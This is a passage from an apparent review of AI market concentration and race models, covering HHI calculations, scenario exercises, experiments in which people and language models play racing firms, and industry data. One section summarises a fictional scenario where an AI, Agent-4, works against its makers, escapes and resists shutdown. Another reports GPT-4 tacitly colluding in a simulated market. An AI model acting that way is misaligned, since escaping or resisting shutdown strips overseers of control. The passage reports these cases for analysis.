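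A doubling of overall progress implies a larger speed-up in software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computing power has not sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration. With Sytsma's other assumptions, those values of m give an upper limit for λ_x of 0.18 to 0.35 instead of 0.5, and between 37 and 54 percent of draws would be positive. Cotra's range describes research that is still only partly automated, so a higher limit may be right for the AGI that Sytsma has in mind.

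It is less clear whether the speed-up will keep growing. Cotra estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast to double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power and the easiest improvements get used up sooner. AI's help has to keep increasing just to sustain the new pace. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

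None of this determines θ, the part of the speed-up that stays with the leader. A lead depends on the difference between two contestants. Suppose two developers each gained 10 points a year on a capability index, and the leader now gains 20. Its lead grows by 10 points a year if the follower still gains 10, stays the same if the follower also gains 20, and shrinks by 5 points a year if the follower gains 25. METR's estimate for Anthropic would be the same in all three cases.

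METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others'. Public scores can also mislead because they leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A fair comparison would need rivals' unreleased models too.

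Even a clearly widening lead would not prove that λ_x is positive, because a constant advantage, such as a larger research budget, can also widen a lead for years. If λ_x is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose the logarithmic gap is 0.2 in the first year and 0.3 in the second. A constant advantage would take it to 0.4 in the third, and growth in proportion to the gap would take it to 0.45. The leader's technology would be 1.49 times as good as the follower's in the first case and 1.57 times as good in the second, a difference that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. Telling the two apart would probably take several more years of comparable scores from at least two developers, and by then a lead that compounded at this rate would already be very large.

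## Scenario exercises and races played by people or language models

A Monte Carlo simulation can cover thousands of parameter values, but its contestants can do only what the equations allow. In Sytsma's model, for instance, the blocs cannot merge, steal each other's technology or sign a treaty. Scenario exercises can include such events because people decide what happens next, by writing a story or playing the contestants in a game. Researchers have also begun letting language models make the contestants' decisions.

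### A few histories in detail

In a scenario exercise, participants work through one history, or a few dozen, and judge at each step what could plausibly come next. This is a good way to find possibilities that a modeller has overlooked, but it gives poor estimates of their odds. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, may sound convincing because every step is likely, yet the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true.

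Counting outcomes over many games doesn't show what caused them. If an alliance forms in 30 out of 40 games, the reason may be the choice of players, the roles on offer or the facilitators' judgement. Nobody can rerun a game with the same people and change only the random draws, because the players would remember the first attempt. By contrast, anyone can rerun Sytsma's four illustrative scenarios, because each is a list of parameter values for the equations.

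Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about the race to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and leading AI companies, mainly American and Chinese. They choose policies and research priorities each turn, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

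In these games, a few actors hold most of the power to steer AI, partly because advanced models need so much computation. More than one team usually wins, and the teams tend to divide into blocs along national lines. International agreements also come up often, as do doubts about whether they will hold.

The roles encourage this apparent few-player outcome, because a player who starts as the American government or an American company has an obvious ally. The patterns are also facilitators' observations, not measurements of market share, so they can't show how concentrated the simulated industry became.

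### A written scenario with four developers

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American race. In the new version, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are about a month behind OpenBrain, and a Chinese developer, DeepCent, is more than six months behind.

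In the story, the four leading developers have become two by November 2027, and none of them won by selling a better product. DeepCent catches up because Chinese hackers steal OpenBrain's models. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge after a leaked memo suggests that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The American president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company.

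Most of the numerical models leave out mergers and government orders, which can concentrate a market much faster than feedback can. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two market shares. Suppose the three American developers each had 30 percent of the market and DeepCent had 10 percent. The HHI would start at 0.28, rise to 0.46 if two of the American developers merged, and reach 0.82 if the third joined them.

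Later in the story, the AI systems become contestants. Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to governments, and more than a dozen countries accept. Three AIs eventually agree to divide outer space, with 50 percent going to the Chinese AI, 25 percent to Agent-4, and 25 percent to the American AI on behalf of the United States and its allies. Those shares give an effective number of 2.7, but the author chose them as the terms of a bargain rather than deriving them from a simulated market.

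The story can't show that adding developers causes such an ending, because it also changes other assumptions. Agent-4 resists being shut down in this story, whereas it accepts shutdown in *AI 2027*'s slower ending. The AI Futures Project also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. A simulation could change these assumptions one at a time.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the project calls the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things happen quite often in its tabletop exercises. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, in which case one different decision near the end would have produced a single winner instead of a three-way split.

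### Experiments and what they measure

Unlike in a written story, a race in an experiment with people or language models can be repeated under the same rules. Most of these experiments study how contestants behave rather than how the market ends up.

| Experiment | Who decides | Size | Is concentration measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-firm market | GPT-4 runs every firm | 3 runs of 300 periods | No final shares published |
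| AI marketplace | Simulated users choose among AI models | 2 scenarios of 200 steps | Yes |
| Race among AI developers | Each developer's own model | Dozens of runs of 3 turns | No, only an overall score |
| Two-player race | People | 340 people finished | No |
| The same race | Seven language models | 60 player records per model | No |

### Five firms run by GPT-4

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, GPT-4 chooses output and cost-cutting investment for each of five firms. Customers spend a fixed total, as in Winter's model. The starting market shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent are the Cournot equilibrium and give an HHI of 0.25. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize profit, the firm's own past results, and the market price and total output, but not the equations or the rivals' costs.

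In the last 50 periods of all three runs, the four largest firms produced less than the equilibrium amount and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium.

The paper doesn't give the final shares, but these results set a minimum for the smallest firm's share. Customers spend a fixed total, so the higher prices mean output was 11 to 24 percent lower. The smallest firm produced more than before in a smaller market, so its share must have risen from 5 percent to at least 5.6 percent, and to at least 6.6 percent in the run with the highest price.

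Suppose total output fell by 18 percent because four of the five firms cut production by an equal percentage, while the smallest firm produced 50 percent more. The HHI would fall from 0.25 to 0.23, but the price would rise by 22 percent.

The paper interprets the high prices as tacit collusion, in which firms restrict output without agreeing to. The best evidence comes from its two-firm tests, where GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played it, and in all three against one that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period. GPT-4 restricted output only against another copy of itself, so a simple failure to understand the market is unlikely to explain the high prices. When the two largest of the five firms had to choose the most profitable response, prices returned almost to equilibrium.

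The experiment is a limited model of a technology race. An investment lowers costs for only one period, and each firm can invest no more than a fifth of its original profit, so no firm can build up a technological lead. Firms also can't enter or leave. The results may not apply to today's models, because the experiments ended in March 2025 and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o found the equilibrium less reliably than GPT-4 in the two-firm tests.

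### A marketplace where users learn

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* models a market in which ten simulated users choose among language models. At each step, five of the users ask a factual question. Each picks a model based on past experience, with a little random exploration, and then adjusts its preference for that model depending on whether the answer was correct.

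In both versions of the experiment, a seventh model joins the original six after 100 steps. In one version, the added model is Qwen3, the most accurate model. In the other, Qwen3 is one of the original six and the added model is DeepSeek V3.2, which has middling accuracy. The table shows shares of all questions in steps 101 to 200.

| Model | Accuracy score | Share if Qwen3 arrives late | Share if DeepSeek arrives late |
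|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43 | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28 | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28 | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19 | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14 | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| **HHI** | | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| **Effective number** | | 4.1 | 2.6 |

If users had divided in proportion to accuracy, the HHI would have been 0.18 and the effective number 5.6. Learning from experience therefore made the market more concentrated than differences in quality alone would have made it. The order of arrival seems to matter too, since the same seven models end up with quite different shares. But the paper doesn't report repeated runs, and with only ten users, a few lucky early answers could explain some of the difference.

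The HHI rose after the newcomer arrived in both versions, from 0.19 to 0.24 in one and from 0.32 to 0.38 in the other. The users were still learning at the time, so the rise doesn't show that entry concentrates a market. A version with no newcomer would separate the effect of entry from the effect of learning.

DeepSeek's results give little support to the paper's other suggestion, that a newcomer to a concentrated market struggles to gain the share its quality deserves. As a newcomer, DeepSeek got a 12.0 percent share, compared with the 13.2 percent its accuracy implied. This was slightly more than it got when it was in the market from the start.

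The models in this market never improve, charge customers or leave, so the experiment is about how customers concentrate a market. It resembles an urn model in which products differ in quality, except that customers respond to their own experience instead of a product's popularity.

### Developers played by their own models

In one open-source simulation of the race to AGI, language models play competing companies. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, investing capital or reducing a competitor's influence. The companies can also message each other. Panels of language models check the proposed actions and judge the companies' behaviour.

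The designers define a "dominant win" as one company finishing with at least twice the runner-up's score. They saw none in dozens of runs across several scenarios, including new tariffs and partial nationalisation. Claude consistently improved most on its starting position.

The lack of a dominant winner is weak evidence about market concentration. The score combines a company's resources with a rating of how well it behaved, so a company could hold most of the computing power and still miss the threshold because of a poor rating. A lead also has little time to compound in three turns, and national limits on computing power hold back the leaders. The judging panels may also be biased, because they consist of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and every contestant except DeepSeek belongs to the same model family as one of the judges.

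### How people race

The two remaining experiments are about risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies. In every round, both players choose between Safe development, which moves them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps and brings a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

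The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The table below shows a player's expected points if both players make the same choice throughout a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

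| Player's choice, rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the lowest risk level, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At the higher levels, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, whether that is Safe or Unsafe.

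Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices in the race.

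The clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level with their rival, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 55 percent chance into 62 percent. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. In the estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

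The rules also make risk unusually attractive to a player who is losing. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is behind risks nothing by making Unsafe moves unless they close the gap. A real company that cuts corners could have an accident even while it is behind.

The game can't measure concentration because its rules award the prize to the leader or split it between tied players. But how people respond to a gap could matter in a model that does measure concentration. In Harris and Vickers's races, followers slow down, which widens the gap. Followers who take more risks to move faster would keep the race closer, at least until one of them had an accident.

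### Can language models stand in for people?

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared them with the human players. They also used a clustering program, which sorted the first five rounds of every player's record into eleven common patterns of moves and positions and left 13 percent of the records unassigned.

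| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Spread of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 95% of records in three patterns |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 93% in two patterns |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | All in two patterns |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% fit no pattern |
| People | 56% | All eleven patterns occur |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe more often than people did, between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

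The comparison includes 340 people but only 60 records per model, so people had more chances to show rare patterns. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a pattern that a model followed in 5 percent of independent races would appear at least once in 60 races about 95 percent of the time. A stronger objection is that 60 records of one model are more like 60 games by the same person than games by 60 people. Using several models would add variety, but each contestant's behaviour would then depend on which model played it.

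A model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose it almost as often as people, but more than half of its records fit none of the common patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time on average, but it did so almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk, whereas people at each risk level ranged from very cautious to very reckless.

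The models also differ in what they respond to. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each next move, the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight for people but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people, with 51 percent of the weight on the rival's previous move, though it played Unsafe much less often than they did.

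Two of the models also played races with three to five contestants. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly changed, at 84 percent when leading and 87 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

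Unsafe moves are faster, so contestants that often choose them tend to become leaders. This may explain the reversal, even if leading does not make a model more likely to choose unsafe moves. The human experiment has the same problem because it did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. A cleaner test would randomly select some players to start a few steps behind.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The seven models compared with people were not given this test and may well have done better.

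The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Some models were tested with six descriptions of the executive, and changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised their Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The averages of the seven models in the main comparison differ by at most 66 points. A researcher who describes one company's leader as bold and another's as careful may therefore determine much of how the race unfolds.

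## How the models compare with observed markets

Experiments with people and language models can show how contestants might behave in a race, but only data from real industries can test whether that behaviour concentrates a market. The comparison is difficult because one firm's 80 percent share of an industry could result from luck, customer loyalty, difficult imitation or high entry costs, and a simulation with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce that share through any of these causes.

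### What a fair test requires

In a good test, a model with one set of parameters should match several features of an industry's history, such as how quickly a leader emerged, how long it stayed ahead and what happened when a new technology arrived. The model should then predict something that the researcher did not use to set the parameters.

Suppose model A produces an industry's actual history in 60 percent of its runs, while model B, which can produce almost any history, does so in 10 percent. That history is then evidence for A over B by a ratio of six to one. If the same happens with two more independent industries, the combined ratio is 216 to one. But if a researcher adjusts B after seeing each history, until B also produces that history in 60 percent of its runs, the three histories are no longer evidence for either model over the other.

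### A model of the computer industry

Nelson and Winter later worried that simulations like their own were too easy to validate because they only had to match very general facts. With two colleagues, they proposed "history-friendly" models, which have to reproduce the sequence of events in a particular industry. *History-Friendly models* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) describes one for the computer industry. In that industry, IBM dominated mainframes, the large machines that companies bought, and kept its lead through several changes of technology. It later won a significant share of the personal computer market but never dominated it.

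In the model, a few firms spend their starting money on research until they have a computer good enough to sell. Large companies mainly want performance and small users mainly want a low price. Each group of customers then chooses computer i with a probability proportional to

M^c₁ × (m + d₁)^c₂ × (A + d₂)^c₃

where M is the computer's merit, m is its maker's market share and A is the maker's advertising. The constants d₁ and d₂ give newcomers a chance. The exponent c₂ measures how far customers follow the crowd or stay with a familiar brand, much like γ in the urn models.

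Suppose the leader has 80 percent of the market and its only rival, with 20 percent, makes a computer with 50 percent more merit. If we ignore advertising and the constants and set c₁ to 1, the leader wins 73 percent of new purchases when c₂ is 1, but 47 percent when c₂ is 0.2.

In a second feedback, sales pay for research, which leads to better computers and more sales. Progress slows as a firm approaches the limit of its technology. Microprocessors eventually raise that limit, and new firms are the first to use them. An established firm must notice the threat, pay to switch to microprocessors and give up much of its experience. It can then enter the PC market through a new division, which starts with a design of average quality and some of the parent's money.

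Malerba and colleagues assumed that mainframe customers were strongly attached to their supplier and PC customers only weakly, because many rival PCs ran the same software as IBM's. In their simulation, one firm takes 80 to 90 percent of the mainframe market within a few years and keeps it. Like IBM's, its PC division gains a substantial share of the PC market but does not dominate it.

### Changing the history

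The result depends on timing as well as loyalty. If microprocessors arrive before a dominant mainframe firm has emerged, new firms get established first and IBM's counterpart never gains a significant share of PCs. IBM's counterpart can dominate PCs if research spending and advertising matter more, switching markets is cheaper, and it gives its new PC division more money. The changes to research and advertising have little effect by themselves.

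Customer loyalty can raise or lower concentration. When Malerba and colleagues reduced the influence of market share on mainframe customers, concentration fell significantly. Yet they also report that a market with less inertia can become more concentrated, because customers move quickly to the best computer and its maker can then outspend its rivals on research. Both effects are plausible, but the paper does not give the parameter values at which one outweighs the other.

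They also tested breaking up the dominant mainframe firm after it reached 75 percent of the market.

| Delay before the break-up | Mainframe market afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Soon concentrated again, though less than without a break-up |
| 5 years | HHI ends between 0.6 and 0.7, lower than without a break-up |
| 10 years | HHI ends about as high as without a break-up |
| 20 years | Two large firms remain |

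If the break-up comes after 10 years, the firm's two halves are already much larger than their other rivals, and one of them pulls ahead. If it comes after 20 years, there is little left to discover, so neither half can gain a decisive lead. The break-up also makes the PC market less concentrated. Both halves enter that market if the break-up is early, but only one does if it is late, with fewer resources than the original firm would have had.

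Adding more firms at the start doesn't prevent dominance. In *History friendly models*, Capone, Malerba and colleagues (2019) tried every number from 6 to 100. More firms kept concentration lower for a while, but it rose steeply towards the end even with 100. In more than 95 percent of the 95,000 runs they analysed, either the original transistor firms or the later microprocessor firms finished with over 80 percent of the mainframe market, though which group won varied. The microprocessor firms did best when the old leader had a close rival, was far from the limit of its technology or had developed a computer that suited customers poorly.

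### Can such a model fit any past?

The match with IBM's history is limited evidence for the model, because Malerba and colleagues chose the main parameters to reflect explanations that historians had already given. The simulation shows that those explanations are consistent, but not that they are right. Malerba, Orsenigo and Winter (1999), in *'History-friendly' models of industry evolution*, the paper that introduced the model, likewise concluded that the formal theory was consistent and could generate the facts it was meant to explain.

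Experiments with the model suggest other explanations for the PC result. Weak customer loyalty could have kept IBM from dominating, but so could the cost of entering a new market or its rivals' head start. IBM's final share isn't enough to tell these causes apart. The computer industry also has only one history, and nobody knows whether IBM's result was typical or lucky.

The model leaves out minicomputers, which came between mainframes and PCs. For a harder test, a researcher could set the parameters using mainframes alone, add the technology behind minicomputers and check whether the simulated market shares match the real ones. The researcher could also estimate customer loyalty directly from records of repeat purchases, leaving one fewer parameter to adjust. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports substantial advances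 since 2007 in methods for comparing such simulations with data.

### AI concentration, layer by layer

AI offers several markets for comparison, because different companies make the chips, run the data centres and develop the AI models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each of these markets using data available in July 2026. The HHI is in points here.

| Layer | Largest shares | HHI | Effective number |
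|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerator chips | One firm, 86% | At least 7,400 | At most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models on OpenRouter | Largest firm, 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
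| Development of frontier models, 2025 | Not given | 490 | 20 |

The leader's share alone accounts for the accelerator chip figure, since the square of that share is about 7,400. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

A race model that treats AI as one market, with a single market share for each contestant, can't reproduce this pattern. A simulation of model developers should produce many survivors, at least for now, while a simulation of chip suppliers should produce something close to a single winner.

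Cen and colleagues, who count business relationships, find the same order but much lower concentration. In their map of the industry, the HHI is equivalent to 18 equal companies for computing hardware, 28 for AI models and 38 for data. The hardware market probably doesn't work as if it had 18 equal suppliers, since one firm sells 86 percent of AI accelerators.

The counting method explains much of the gap. A chip order worth billions can count as one relationship, just like a small partnership. The network also includes customers, so if each relationship counts once for both companies, a monopolist that supplies 100 customers has only half of the total, and the HHI is about 0.25 instead of 1.

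### Why measures of the model market disagree

The index of 490 for model development counts releases, so a company that publishes ten little-used models has ten times the weight of one that publishes a single very popular model. It shows how many organisations can build frontier models but does not measure how customers divide among them.

OpenRouter's figures measure use by an unusual group of customers, who have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. The figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, so the index of 1,150 probably understates concentration among AI users as a whole.

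A developer's share of revenue can differ sharply from its share of use because prices differ. Suppose one developer handles 60 percent of the text at $1 per million tokens and another handles 40 percent at $10. The cheaper developer leads in use but gets only 13 percent of the revenue. The HHI is 0.52 by use and 0.77 by revenue.

Measured concentration also depends on which companies are counted as one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. These shares alone give an HHI of about 0.25. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one raises the HHI to at least 0.48.

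### Many firms, two countries

Concentration looks much higher when the contestants are countries. On OpenRouter in July 2026, Chinese developers had about 66 percent of use and American developers 33 percent, which gives an HHI of 0.54 and an effective number of 1.8 countries. The same market had an effective number of 8.7 firms. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, because

HHI by firm = sum over countries of (country's share)² × (HHI among that country's firms)

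If the Chinese and American industries were equally concentrated internally, each would have an HHI of about 0.21, or nearly five equal developers.

Frontier model releases are also concentrated by country. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025 and American organisations released 68, giving a country HHI of about 4,100. Akimitsu reports that this index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July and could change considerably.

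Two-bloc models such as Sytsma's fit the country figures better than the firm figures. They make sense if companies in the same country share what matters most in the race, such as access to chips. They can't show whether competition inside each bloc would leave one dominant company or five.

The OpenRouter data also conflict with the assumption in Sytsma's model that a bloc can deploy only as much AI as its own hardware can run. The United States has far more computing power than China, yet Chinese models handle twice as much of the platform's traffic as American ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, including on American hardware. A country's models can therefore be popular abroad without domestic data centres to run them, though the company that runs a model may earn more from it than the company that built it.

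### Scale and the risk of tipping

Korinek and Vipra think a few companies, or just one, could still come to dominate today's crowded market for models. The main reason is that training a frontier model is very expensive but serving another customer is cheap, and one model can do many kinds of work. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

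In the Cournot model, a market can support at most √(S/F) developers, where S is total sales and F is the cost of competing. If F grows by a factor of 3.09 a year while S only doubles, that limit falls by about 20 percent a year, so a market with room for ten developers would have room for five in a little over three years. If sales quadruple every year instead, the limit rises. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

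Some companies have already given up competing independently. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason. Most simulations would treat these deals as ordinary exits, but in each one a larger company gained staff from the company that dropped out.

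Anyone with enough money could still enter the market. Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months. In Winter's routinized regime, by contrast, newcomers could not match the accumulated knowledge of established firms.

Other forces that helped online platforms tip are weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little directly when other people join. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of better quality, and it may help a follower more than the leader if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Inertia is stronger, since people often stay with the service they know. Korinek and Vipra add that a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster, a force that platforms lacked. A positive λ_x represents this effect in Sytsma's model.

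### Copying the leader

A follower can slow or prevent tipping by imitating the leader. In AI, one method is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This resembles the imitation in Nelson and Winter's simulations, but it requires access to the stronger model. A developer that keeps its best model private can use it for research while rivals can copy only an older one.

Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to catch-up. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor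 among several. None of these reports gives a figure for the rate of imitation, which a race model requires.

### Limiting the follower's chips

The United States also restricts the hardware that Chinese developers can use. Until recently, they could avoid some export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Sytsma tested the opposite case, in which the follower tries to restrict the leader.

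According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The effect on the race depends on how far each release catches up with the leader. Suppose each new model is three months behind the leader when it comes out, and the gap then grows until the next release. The follower is six months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and nine months behind if it releases one a year. In that case, losing access widens the average gap by three months, but the gap doesn't keep growing from one release cycle to the next.

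If each release instead brought a fixed improvement, the gap would grow every year, because halving the number of releases would halve the follower's rate of progress. Distillation makes fixed improvements less likely, because a later release can copy a better model. The rule was only weeks old in early December, too recent for its effect to show.

Controls can work in the other direction too. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that it hardly affects the chip's price. If gallium were 0.01 percent of the cost, a tenfold increase in its price would add only about 0.09 percent. Losing the supply altogether could still stop production. Sytsma's single measure of hardware can't represent a race in which each side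 depends on something the other controls.

### Which mechanisms fit

The evidence fits rapid catch-up in capability better than a race in which the first developer to reach a milestone shuts out the rest. Korinek and Vipra wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. OpenAI had improved its own models by then, but users preferred its best one to Google's best only about 55 percent of the time.

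The reason the others caught up is less clear. Copying, independent research and larger budgets would all have narrowed the gap. Restrictions on chips and on distillation could help separate these causes if the two kinds of restriction don't tighten at the same time. If Chinese developers fall behind after losing access to chips, while they can still query the best American models, copying alone was not enough. If they keep up, computing power was probably less of a limit than it seemed, or they found another source of it.

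Customer loyalty also seems to matter, more in some markets than in others. OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue in late 2024, although its lead in quality was small. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, every developer has less than a fifth of the usage. This contrast resembles that between mainframes and PCs in the history-friendly model. However, OpenAI also reached customers through Microsoft's products, so its lead in users is an imperfect measure of loyalty.

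For chips, the evidence fits both high entry costs and difficult imitation, and a market share of 90 or 100 percent doesn't show which matters more. The history of attempted entry would be more useful. Years of failed attempts by well-funded rivals would show that the technology was hard to copy, while a lack of attempts could mean that the market was too small to repay the cost of entry.

The large number of model developers is just as ambiguous. It could last, if imitation stays easy and customers want different things, or it could be the early stage before a shake-out. Korinek and Vipra note that many online platforms went through years of entry, fierce competition and losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Market shares in 2026 fit both possibilities. The companies' accounts may be more informative, because a developer that doesn't cover its training costs from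 sales may leave the market as soon as investors stop funding it.
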